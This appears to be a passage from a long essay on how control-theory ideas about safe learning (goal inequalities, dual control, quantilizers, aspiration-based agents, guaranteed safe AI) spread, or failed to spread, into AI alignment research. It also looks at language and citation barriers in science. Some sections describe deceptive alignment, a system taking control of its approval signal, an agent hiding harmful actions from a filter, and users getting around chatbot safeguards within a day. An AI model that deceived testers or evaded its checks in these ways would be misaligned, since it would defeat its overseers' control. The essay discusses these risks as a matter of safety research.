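None of the 2016 paper's 170 references is by Tsetlin, Feldbaum, Yakubovich or Krasovskii, and none is about exploitation-oriented learning or Chinese control theory. The Japanese papers it cites are about statistics, such as detecting sudden changes in a data stream. European work is better represented, with two papers on safe tuning and exploration from the Zurich group that extended SafeOpt, and an overview of safe exploration from Prague.

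Two later texts give a broadly similar picture. *AI Alignment* (2023) is a very long survey from Peking University, for which the table covers authors with surnames up to Q. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that dangerous AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees.

| Text | Soviet | Continental European | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
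| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | none | Zurich and Prague groups; García and Fernández; a book on worst-case control | statistics only | nothing on control |
| *AI Alignment* (A to Q) | no Feldbaum or Krasovskii | two textbooks co-written by Åström; a survey of reinforcement learning for control; García and Fernández | no Miyazaki | Safe RLHF and BeaverTails; no Derong Liu or Shengbo Eben Li |
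| Dalrymple and colleagues | none | mostly formal verification | two books on statistics | the Peking survey itself |

The Peking survey cites its own university's constrained training method but not Altman's theory of constrained decision processes. A more recent review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), also cites work from older engineering fields, including aviation safety, hospital care and accidents in complex organisations.

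These lists are weak evidence of neglect. *Concrete Problems* discusses reinforcement learning at length without citing Bellman or Watkins, so a missing name doesn't show that its authors thought less of foreign work or didn't know about it. Also, much alignment research is about interpreting neural networks or learning human preferences, and papers on those topics have little reason to cite Feldbaum.

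Alignment researchers can also encounter ideas second-hand. *Concrete Problems* cites García and Fernández, whose survey covers Heger's worst-case rule and Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on risk. It also cites two reachability analysis papers co-written by Claire Tomlin, which treat control as a game against a disturbance, much as Krasovskii and Subbotin did. Three texts are too few to represent a field, but they show some of the ideas that reached it.

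### Taken up, renamed or missing

The idea of recoverable states did reach alignment researchers. *Concrete Problems* describes reachability analysis as improving performance while ensuring that a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region. That policy is the same idea as the backup policy in the Munich gas-turbine study. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a guarantee that a drone will stay in a safe region as routine engineering. They also want a trustworthy backup controller for systems that can't simply be switched off, such as a moving car. Constrained optimisation reached alignment researchers too, and Safe RLHF uses it.

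Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the way the Soviet researcher Yakubovich modelled disturbances. He allowed any disturbance within a known limit, without considering how likely each one was. Their model would specify a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the system would have to be safe for every one of them. They call this *nondeterminism*, a term from computer science.

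Dual control is the clearest omission. *Concrete Problems* suggests that an agent in an uncertain situation could move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. It calls this a "mostly unexplored challenge" for the next generation of reinforcement learning. Control engineers had studied the general problem since Feldbaum, but they could compute exact solutions only for tiny problems, so the challenge was still largely open for learners that work with images or speech.

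The texts also lack close equivalents of Yakubovich's limit on the number of corrections, the bursts that follow long quiet periods, and Xie and Guo's limit on what feedback can do. By contrast, alignment researchers rebuilt satisficing almost from scratch.

### Quantilizers

The word "satisficing" comes from the American economist Herbert Simon, so alignment researchers had an American source for the idea and didn't need Yakubovich or Miyazaki. They also had their own reason to want it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't cover market crashes, a system that maximises profit has no reason to avoid causing one.

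Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer design. It starts from a *base distribution*, which describes how often a trusted source, such as a group of experienced people, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random.

Suppose a delivery company has a large record of its dispatchers' daily plans. One plan in 100,000 blocks a hospital's ambulance entrance, which saves so much time that the plan gets the highest score. A maximiser would choose that plan every day. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1 per cent of plans, so it chooses the harmful one once in 1,000 days on average.

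The general guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. Cutting the distribution down to a fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm c that is never negative,

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under the base distribution

Nobody has to know what c is. The guarantee covers harms that the designer never thought of, which none of the older methods offers.

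A quantilizer still depends on the base distribution being very safe. With q = 0.01, the harm can be a hundred times as frequent as it was among the dispatchers. Over 1,000 days, the chance of blocking the ambulance entrance at least once can rise from about 1 per cent to 63 per cent. A smaller q gives better plans but less protection, and at q = 0.00001 the guarantee gives no protection in this example. It also can't find a good plan that the dispatchers would never have used.

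### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues removed maximisation from the goal itself. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the reward with several measured quantities, none of which the agent tries to maximise. The user specifies an *aspiration*, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of these quantities. In one example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

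The agent first needs to know which totals are possible. The Bellman equation gives one number for each state, but here each state has a whole set of achievable totals:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [ f(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]

V(s) = all mixtures of the sets Q(s,a)

Here f is the change in the measured quantities at each step. Suppose a cart makes two trips and can carry 0, 2 or 4 parts on each. Before the last trip, the expected number of parts still to be carried can be anything from 0 to 4, because the load can be random. Before the first trip, the range is 0 to 8.

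The user asks for an expected total of 5:

1. The agent picks a load freely, say 2. The remaining 3 parts are within the range for the last trip, so it carries 2.
2. On the last trip the agent again picks 2, which is one part too few. It balances this with the opposite choice, 4, and takes each with a probability of one half.

The cart delivers either 4 or 6 parts, but the average is 5, as required. With several quantities, the ranges become shapes in several dimensions. The agent then uses one more reference policy than there are quantities, and the results of these policies surround the target.

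The free choice in each step leaves room to consider safety. One of the measures that Dima and colleagues suggest, *disordering potential*, estimates how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. Without chance events, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to it. A robot with three steps left and two actions at each has 8 possible sequences. If it picked up a tool that gave it ten actions at each step, it would have 1,000. An agent that prefers low values would tend to leave the tool alone. Dima and colleagues see strict optimisation of any kind as a source of risk, so they advise against strictly minimising even this measure. They suggest choosing at random, with a preference for low values.

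An aspiration can also limit the probability of an event. The user might ask for at least a 90 per cent chance of a delivery and at most a 4 per cent chance of a crash. Geibel and Wysotzki limit risk in the same way as the second condition, but they also tell the agent to get as much reward as possible within that limit.

The algorithm always fulfils an achievable aspiration if the model of the world is correct and finite and the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in the state ensures the last condition. Learning is less developed, and Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results, for agents with a single measured quantity.

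### Four ways of being good enough

| Method | What it guarantees | Main problem it addresses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inequalities | a limited number of errors above the tolerance | an unknown system | a measured error and limited noise |
| Rational policy | an average reward above zero | behaviour that never succeeds | a reward for success |
| Quantilizer | expected harm at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | a score that leaves something out | ordinary behaviour that is already safe |
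| Aspiration-based agent | expected totals within a chosen set | extreme behaviour caused by maximising | a correct model |

Yakubovich accepted good-enough results because he didn't know the system, whereas Taylor and Heitzig accept them because they don't trust the goal. The Japanese researchers come closest to the alignment researchers' motive, since they doubted that designers could choose the right reward values. But a rational policy only has to meet a minimum, and its definition doesn't discourage earning an enormous reward in a way nobody intended.

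Goal inequalities are better in this respect because the controller stops adjusting once the error is within tolerance, so it doesn't keep exploiting a flaw in the measurement for ever smaller gains. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise write that a safety requirement must be possible to satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Stopping helps only if the measurement is roughly right. If the cart's position sensor is wrong by two metres, the cart will stop two metres from its mark every time, and the controller won't adjust its settings.

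Another difference is that Yakubovich's guarantee applies to every error, while an aspiration applies to an average. A cart that must stop within half a metre of its mark could fulfil an aspiration about its average position by stopping two metres short on half its trips and two metres past on the rest. To rule this out, the user would have to include the size of each miss among the measured quantities.

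Dima and colleagues compare their agents with satisficers, quantilizers and several other designs, but not with goal inequalities or exploitation-oriented learning. "Reinvention" is a fair description of the basic step, which replaces a maximum with a set of acceptable results. It describes the proofs less well, because Yakubovich's theorem would not have given either Taylor or Heitzig the guarantee they wanted.

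### What a language model can supply

Alignment researchers today worry most about *language-model agents*, which carry out tasks by running programs, browsing the web and sending messages. The older methods would require several things that are easy to get from a cart or a turbine but harder to get from these agents.

The first is a measurable state. Safety filters need a function h that is positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. Such a function is easy to define for some computer tasks. Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to a new server. If it deletes the old copy before the new one is complete, the data are permanently lost. Let h be the number of complete copies minus one. A small program outside the agent could then block any deletion that would make h negative. The program would need a reliable way to check that a copy is complete, but no information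 about how the agent works.

Harmful advice is much more difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Under one definition they discuss, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. To use this definition, somebody has to choose the default, list the alternatives and predict the results of each.

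An engineer could instead train a classifier to score unfinished replies and use its score as h. With a barrier condition that lets h fall by at most half at each word, a reply with a score of 0.8 could continue only with words that keep the score at 0.4 or above. A chatbot has an advantage over a car because it can nearly always stop or refuse. But the guarantee would cover only the classifier's score, so a user could still collect harmful instructions in harmless pieces over several conversations.

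Many of the older proofs also need a known limit on disturbances. A user trying to break a chatbot's safeguards won't stay within limits that engineers measured with friendly users. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

The Japanese penalty rules need labelled penalties, which people can provide by marking replies as harmful. But each penalty rule pairs one particular input with one action, and a long conversation almost never repeats word for word, so a table of banned pairs would hardly ever apply. A neural network can extend the ban to similar conversations, but then the simple limit on the number of penalties no longer holds.

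Stability arguments matter most for systems that keep learning. A model can't develop the slow drift and sudden bursts of an adaptive controller during use if developers fix its parameters before release, but it could if it kept training on its users' conversations. Months of good answers to routine questions would then be weak evidence of how it would respond to an unusual one.

Dual control may be the easiest idea to transfer, at least informally. Suppose an agent thinks a script has a 10 per cent chance of destroying data, which would be a loss of 100 units, while testing the script on a copy counts as a loss of 1 unit. Running it untested has an expected loss of 10 units, so testing it first is much better. A purely cautious agent might refuse to run the script, learn nothing, and refuse again the next day. This calculation depends on the agent having a sensible probability, just as a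 cautious controller depends on an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty.

Constraints have already produced results on language models, where Safe RLHF reduced harmful replies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies a similar adjustable multiplier while the model writes its reply. Both methods constrain a learned estimate of harm, so they don't show that the stricter guarantees of control theory can carry over to language models.

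### The case that little was lost

The older methods address what many alignment researchers consider the easier problem, which is how to achieve a known goal. A control engineer knows what the cart should do and has to make it happen without fully knowing how the cart behaves. In alignment, stating the goal is a large part of the problem. Designers usually have to replace what they want with something they can measure, and the measurement can stop reflecting what they want once a capable system starts to optimise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A proof that the measured error will stay within tolerance does not prevent it.

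A correct goal might not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system may fail to take on the goal its designers specified. For example, a system trained to maximise human approval might learn to take control of how people give approval. This problem doesn't arise in Yakubovich's theory, where the algorithm is a short formula with no hidden goal.

Deception makes this worse. Some researchers fear *deceptive alignment*, in which a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. The Soviet theory of games treated the wind or another player as an intelligent opponent, but it always assumed that the controller was on the engineer's side. None of the work on adaptive control, penalty rules or safe exploration deals with a controller that might work against the engineer.

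Exact dual control and worst-case guarantees about what feedback can do are also hard to scale. Yakubovich's limit on corrections relies on linear equations, but correcting one answer in a large neural network can spoil others. On this view, a researcher in 2016 would have gained some useful examples and warnings from reading all of the older literature, but few tools.

This seems right about the proofs but less convincing about the overall design, because some of the older methods don't depend on the learner's objective.

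### Checking the action instead of the motive

A safety filter checks each action, whatever the reasons behind it. The proposal for *guaranteed safe AI* extends this to AI systems in general. It combines a *world model* that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the actions meet the specification according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the system or on whether anyone can interpret it. Behaving well during tests doesn't help a deceptive system if the verifier also checks all its later actions.

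They also answer the objection that the goal is hard to specify. Most other approaches to safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, or at least of what developers should train it for, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. Not every specification has to describe all of human values, and they propose starting with modest ones, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser be provably unable to make certain pathogens. The copies of the database are a specification of this kind.

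The weakest part is probably the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

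They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for a good model to exist. But it doesn't quite follow that the people who need such a model would have it. The AI system could have a good model of the world while the verifier still relied on a cruder one, and a dangerous system would look for plans that exploit the difference.

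Even a small gap in the filter then matters much more than it does for a cart. Suppose the filter wrongly permits one action in a million. A learner that explores at random would take such an action about once in a million choices, but an agent that searches for the highest score could take it on its first attempt if the harm happens to raise the score.

The old and new ideas could work together here. If the agent behind the filter were a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and only one action in a million from its base distribution was one of these mistakes, the chance of making one would be at most one in 10,000 per choice. An ordinary program outside the language model could also do the ranking and the random choice, so the model's goals couldn't affect those two steps. But the model would still supply the candidate actions. If it had learned to hide harmful actions among ordinary-looking ones,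 the base distribution would no longer be safe, and the guarantee would provide very little protection.

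## Why did some of these ideas travel and others not?

Dual control is one of the best-known ideas in control theory, although hardly anyone has computed an exact solution. Yakubovich's goal inequalities are much easier to compute, but many control engineers don't know them. Nagumo's theorem was so little known that other mathematicians had to prove it again. There are few data on how these ideas spread, so the best measurements of how ideas spread come from other fields, mainly chemistry and patents.

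### Language and translation

English speakers could read a good deal of Soviet control theory because American publishers translated whole journals. Other work appeared in English late or not at all. Matveev and colleagues' bibliography lists the English versions of some of the Leningrad school's publications.

| Work | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Yakubovich, theory of adaptive systems | 1968 | 1968 |
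| Yakubovich, algorithms for endless lists of inequalities | 1969 | 1970 |
| Fradkov, related algorithms | 1972 | 1978 |
| Yakubovich, machines that learn to recognise patterns | 1963 | 2021–22 |
| Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich, textbook on adaptive control | 1981 | none listed |

Books were the least likely to be translated, because a publisher had to choose each one, whereas a translated journal included every article automatically. No publisher chose the 1970 book on pattern recognition by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. In 1985, an English-speaking student could read Yakubovich's four- or five-page notes, but not the textbook that brought them together.

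A bad translation could hinder an idea almost as much as no translation. The 1969 book *Naukometriya* gave the quantitative study of science its name. Systran, an early translation program, produced its only English version for the US Air Force in 1971. In *Limited western circulation of Soviet scientometrics*, Kwiecień, Kislenko and Kulczycki (2026) found that the program had obscured key ideas, which they think plausibly contributed to the book's limited reception in the West. They also point to restricted distribution and the Cold War, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

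Several key Japanese papers had no English version, including the 1994 rationality theorem, the 2001 paper on avoiding penalties, and Miyazaki and colleagues' 1999 survey of profit sharing. The survey's catalogue entry has an English title, so English speakers could find out that it existed but couldn't read it.

Patents provide a cleaner measure of the effect of language alone. *Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion* (Higham and Nagaoka, 2022) studied 1,385 inventions that Japanese firms had sought to patent only in Japan and the United States. The Japanese text always became public 18 months after the first filing. Until a change in American law took effect in 2000, the English text became public only when the United States granted the patent. After that, it usually came out at 18 months too.

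Relative to Japanese inventors, the new law cut the time American inventors took to first cite a Japanese patent by 12.9 per cent, or about six months on a near-median wait of 1,400 days. The law made almost no difference where Europe's patent office had already published an English text after 18 months. Higham and Nagaoka estimate that language explained almost half of the Americans' extra delay. The benefit went almost entirely to small firms and firms with little investment in Japan, probably because other firms already had reason to pay for translations.

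Two other studies suggest that language matters. *Patents and knowledge diffusion* (Buettner, Firat and Raiteri, 2022) examined what happened after Google added machine-translated Chinese patents to its search service in 2013. American inventors then cited those patents more often, relative to patents that Google translated only in 2016. Higham and Nagaoka caution that Chinese inventions were also improving at the time, so the effect of translation is hard to isolate. *Linguistic distance to English impedes research performance* (Cao, Sickles and colleagues, 2024) found that universities publish less in top journals the more their local language differs from English. For example, universities in Dutch-speaking regions did 12 per cent better than those in French-speaking ones after adjustment for other differences.

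The effect could be larger for theory than for patents. Companies have a commercial reason to look for rival inventions, but a mathematician can work for years without learning that someone has already proved the same theorem in another language.

A language barrier doesn't explain why Yakubovich's method stayed obscure, since two of his central papers were available in English by 1970. Lyapunov's method spread further than any other idea in this history, although his 1892 work wasn't fully translated into English until 1992. Before then, readers had a 1907 French translation and, later, English textbooks.

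The main idea of the untranslated 1970 book also reached English-speaking readers, because Aizerman and his colleagues had described it in articles from 1964 that appeared in English. They used a *potential function*, now usually called a kernel, to separate groups of points that no flat boundary can divide. On a dartboard, for instance, no straight line separates the darts near the centre from those around the rim. If each dart also has a height equal to its squared distance from the centre, a flat sheet can pass between the two groups. Kernels work in a similar way. When Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik combined them with Vapnik's classifier in 1992, they cited one of the 1964 articles.

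### Politics and nationality

The Cold War made Soviet science harder to obtain but also made Americans more eager to read it. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* describes a 12-week televised language course that drew more than 10,000 regular viewers, though its organisers had expected only about 250 scientists in upstate New York to watch.

Soviet scientists seem to have paid more attention to Western work than Western scientists paid to theirs. Garfield (1974), in *Russian Journal References and Citations in the Science Citation Index Databank*, counted citations in both directions for 1972. Non-Russian journals made only 15 per cent of the citations to Russian journals from the 75 journals that cited them most. They received 77 per cent of the citations that Russian journals made to the 75 journals they cited most. The counts cover all of science and are imprecise,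 partly because a translated article often cites its own Russian original. Garfield tried to remove such citations, and thought it was too early to judge how well cover-to-cover translation of Russian journals worked.

Few Soviet scientists published in the West. Pendlebury's *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?* reports that Western journals carried only 17 per cent of about 29,300 Soviet articles surveyed in 1984, and that share had not risen significantly by 1987, despite glasnost. Politics also restricted which Western ideas could reach Communist countries. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* reports that translations of Western books there jumped to Western levels after Communism collapsed.

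Emigration helped older work spread. When Soviet scientists moved to the United States, citations of their Soviet-era papers rose relative to citations of similar papers by colleagues who stayed. Vapnik left Moscow for Bell Laboratories, while Yakubovich stayed in Leningrad.

For China, the most careful evidence comes from chemistry. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) found in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* that Chinese articles received 48 per cent fewer American citations than articles from other countries outside the United States. The gap fell to 34 per cent when they adjusted for the year of publication, and to 24 per cent when they also adjusted for the journal.

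They then looked more closely at leading chemists. They matched 6,905 Chinese articles with 9,287 others by journal, year, team size, the lead researcher's career stage and citations from outside the United States. For each article, they used a text-matching program to list later American articles on the same topic, and checked which cited it. The average chance of a citation was 3.2 per cent. The chance was about 0.9 percentage points lower for a Chinese article than for a comparable one, or 28 per cent of the average.

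All the journals were in English, so the language of the articles can't explain the citation discount. Ethnic prejudice also seems unlikely to be the main cause, because chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China had no similar discount. Training in the United States roughly halved the discount. Personal contact mattered even more. An American team was five percentage points more likely to cite a chemist from any country if the team included one of the chemist's past collaborators.

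A similar discount might apply to Chinese control theory, but it would only reduce the work's visibility, not hide it completely. It probably doesn't apply to the Japanese work, since Qiu and colleagues found no significant discount for Japanese chemists. Raw citation counts can also make Chinese work look more widely used than it is. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) finds that China has the strongest tendency of any major country to cite its own research in nearly every field studied.

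### Where the papers appeared

Some of the Soviet discussion never reached any journal. Tsypkin's team ran 13 school-seminars on adaptation, usually with 50 to 100 participants, but Fradkov and Polyak write that only three produced published reports. Much of the later Japanese work appeared in English, but in a journal published in Tokyo that researchers who follow the main machine-learning conferences have little reason to read.

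Adjusting for the journal reduced the gap in American citations of Chinese chemistry by ten percentage points, so the journal probably explains part of the gap. But better journals also select better papers, so this doesn't show that the same paper would have gained that many readers by appearing in a better journal. Garfield suspected that Soviet scientists' highly cited articles in foreign journals would have had less impact in Russian ones, but he had not yet tested this.

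The Soviet cases fit this explanation poorly. *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* published Feldbaum's papers on dual control, an early paper by Vapnik in 1963, and a 21-page paper by Yakubovich on self-learning behaviour in 1969. Feldbaum and Vapnik became famous in the West for this work, but Yakubovich did not. In 1992, he and Bondarko explained goal inequalities in English in an international journal of adaptive control, but by then the people developing Q-learning mostly published in machine-learning venues.

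### The same problem in two vocabularies

In 2026, after decades of exchange between control theory and reinforcement learning, Vernade and colleagues, who come from both fields, still described a "significant gap" between them. Some of their examples show how easily the terminology could mislead a reader. In control theory, a *continuous* process runs without being divided into separate attempts. Reinforcement learning researchers call that *continuing*, and usually use "continuous" for states or actions that can take any value in a range. Control theorists call the assumption that some setting of the controller would produce the desired behaviour a *matching assumption*, while reinforcement learning researchers would call a similar assumption *realisability*.

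In exploitation-oriented learning, Miyazaki calls a policy rational if its average reward is above zero, whereas economists usually use the word for the best available policy. An English speaker who saw "rational policy making" in a title could easily expect a method for finding the best policy. Someone searching for "safe exploration" would also be unlikely to find a paper about persistent excitation.

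Interested readers can get past such differences, as Hellman and Cover did with Tsetlin's work. Feldbaum's conflict between learning and steering also reached machine learning, where, as Annaswamy and Fradkov point out, it is often called exploration and exploitation.

The difference in aims is harder to overcome, and engineers had reasons for putting stability before optimality. In 1978 John Doyle asked how much error a standard optimal design for systems with noisy sensors was guaranteed to tolerate before the system became unstable. The whole abstract of his paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, reads "There are none." Engineers who remember that result are likely to check a new method's guarantees before looking at its scores.

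### Benchmarks and adequate policies

Shared benchmarks make it difficult for a method to get credit for being good enough. Suppose three controllers have to stop a cart within 50 centimetres of a mark:

- Controller A has an average error of 5 centimetres, but once in a thousand trips it misses by two metres.
- Controller B has an average error of 20 centimetres and never misses by more than 45.
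- Controller C has an average error of 35 centimetres and never misses by more than 40.

A benchmark based on average error ranks A first, B second and C third. By Yakubovich's standard, A fails, and B and C are equally acceptable. The inventor of C can prove that the cart will never go off the dock, but the proof doesn't improve C's rank, which depends only on average error.

Miyazaki's standard is even harder to reward with a benchmark score. Almost any published method earns more than nothing on the benchmark, so proving that it will do so doesn't raise its score. Learning quickly may not help either. The deep Q-network whose Atari results appeared in *Nature* in 2015 trained on 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. A learner that reached an adequate policy on the first day and then stopped improving would compare poorly in the final results, even if it had been far ahead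 for most of the first week.

Vernade and colleagues also mention the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use a lot of computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers who take this as advice will have little interest in a guarantee that requires an engineer to know the form of the equations or the size of the largest disturbance.

Benchmarks can't fully explain why some ideas travelled, however, because reinforcement learning researchers came to rely on large shared ones mainly in the 2010s, half a century after Yakubovich's first papers on learning. Benchmarks can also test how well a system learns from limited experience, as a later Atari test does by allowing only about two hours of play, and the Peking group's Safety-Gymnasium records harm separately from reward. Benchmarks catch some failures that proofs miss. A realistic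 test could have revealed the instability that Rohrs and his colleagues found in controllers with correct stability proofs.

### Perhaps the methods weren't good enough

Many of the ideas may have stayed local simply because they didn't work well on large or complicated problems. Exact dual control, goal inequalities and the original form of profit sharing all had this weakness, and set-based safety methods weren't practical until computers improved.

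Mathematical limits can also stop a famous result from spreading further. In 1978 Vladimir Kharitonov published a theorem about systems whose coefficients are known only to lie within certain ranges. Such a system has infinitely many possible versions, but Kharitonov proved that if four particular versions are stable, all of them are. The theorem attracted worldwide interest in the 1980s. However, Fradkov and Polyak write that many of the hopes it raised failed because researchers could not extend it to uncertain matrices, discrete-time systems or cases where the coefficients depend nonlinearly on the unknowns.

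This explanation is probably right about part of the older work, but it does not easily explain dual control, which became famous despite being almost impossible to compute. Fradkov and Polyak note that Feldbaum's work later appeared in a collection of 25 seminal papers in control. An idea can spread as a way of thinking about a problem even when the exact method has little practical use.

These ideas may also have scaled badly because few researchers worked on them, rather than the other way around. Q-learning scaled badly in its original form too, but many researchers worked on it for a quarter of a century before the 2015 Atari results. Goal inequalities and exploitation-oriented learning received far less work, so nobody knows how well they would have scaled with similar effort.

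There is also little evidence that exploitation-oriented learning performed worse than its rivals in fair comparisons. It outperformed Q-learning in several published experiments, but its supporters ran most of them and could choose tasks that suited it. Independent tests on standard problems would be stronger evidence.

### What the successes had in common

| Idea | Available in English | What it offered outsiders | Outcome |
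|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov's method | in textbooks long before the 1992 translation | stability proofs that they lacked | standard in control |
| Dual control | from the early 1960s | a clear account of a familiar conflict | famous, but rarely used in its exact form |
| Vapnik's theory | as a book from 1982 | a classifier that did well on their own tests | standard in machine learning |
| Goal inequalities | two key papers by 1970 | a guarantee of staying within a tolerance | little known |
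| Exploitation-oriented learning | several papers from the late 1990s | a rational policy after few trials | used mainly in Japan |
| Peking University's tools | from the start, with code | ready-made methods and tests | researchers elsewhere build on them |

The ideas that spread helped people do something they were already trying to do. For example, Lyapunov's method gave engineers a stable replacement for the MIT rule. Vapnik's theory had been available in English for about a decade but became widely popular only after he and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories turned it into the support vector machine. American researchers could adopt it without changing what they counted as success, since in 1995 it matched one of the best neural networks at reading handwritten digits.

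Goal inequalities and exploitation-oriented learning required more of readers, who had to accept an adequate result in place of the best one. Both also competed with other methods. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe Yakubovich as working independently on the same problem that Western engineers were solving with Lyapunov's method, so anyone who read his 1968 paper in English already had another way to prove stability. By the time most of the English papers on exploitation-oriented learning appeared, Q-learning was well established and already had a textbook on it.

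Six cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a general rule, and the most recent success is the hardest to interpret. HC-RLHF, one of the successors to the Peking group's Safe RLHF method, came from the University of Massachusetts, where Sutton and Barto had developed temporal-difference learning four decades earlier. But the Peking group published in English at the main conferences, used the mainstream's terms and released its code for free, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most.
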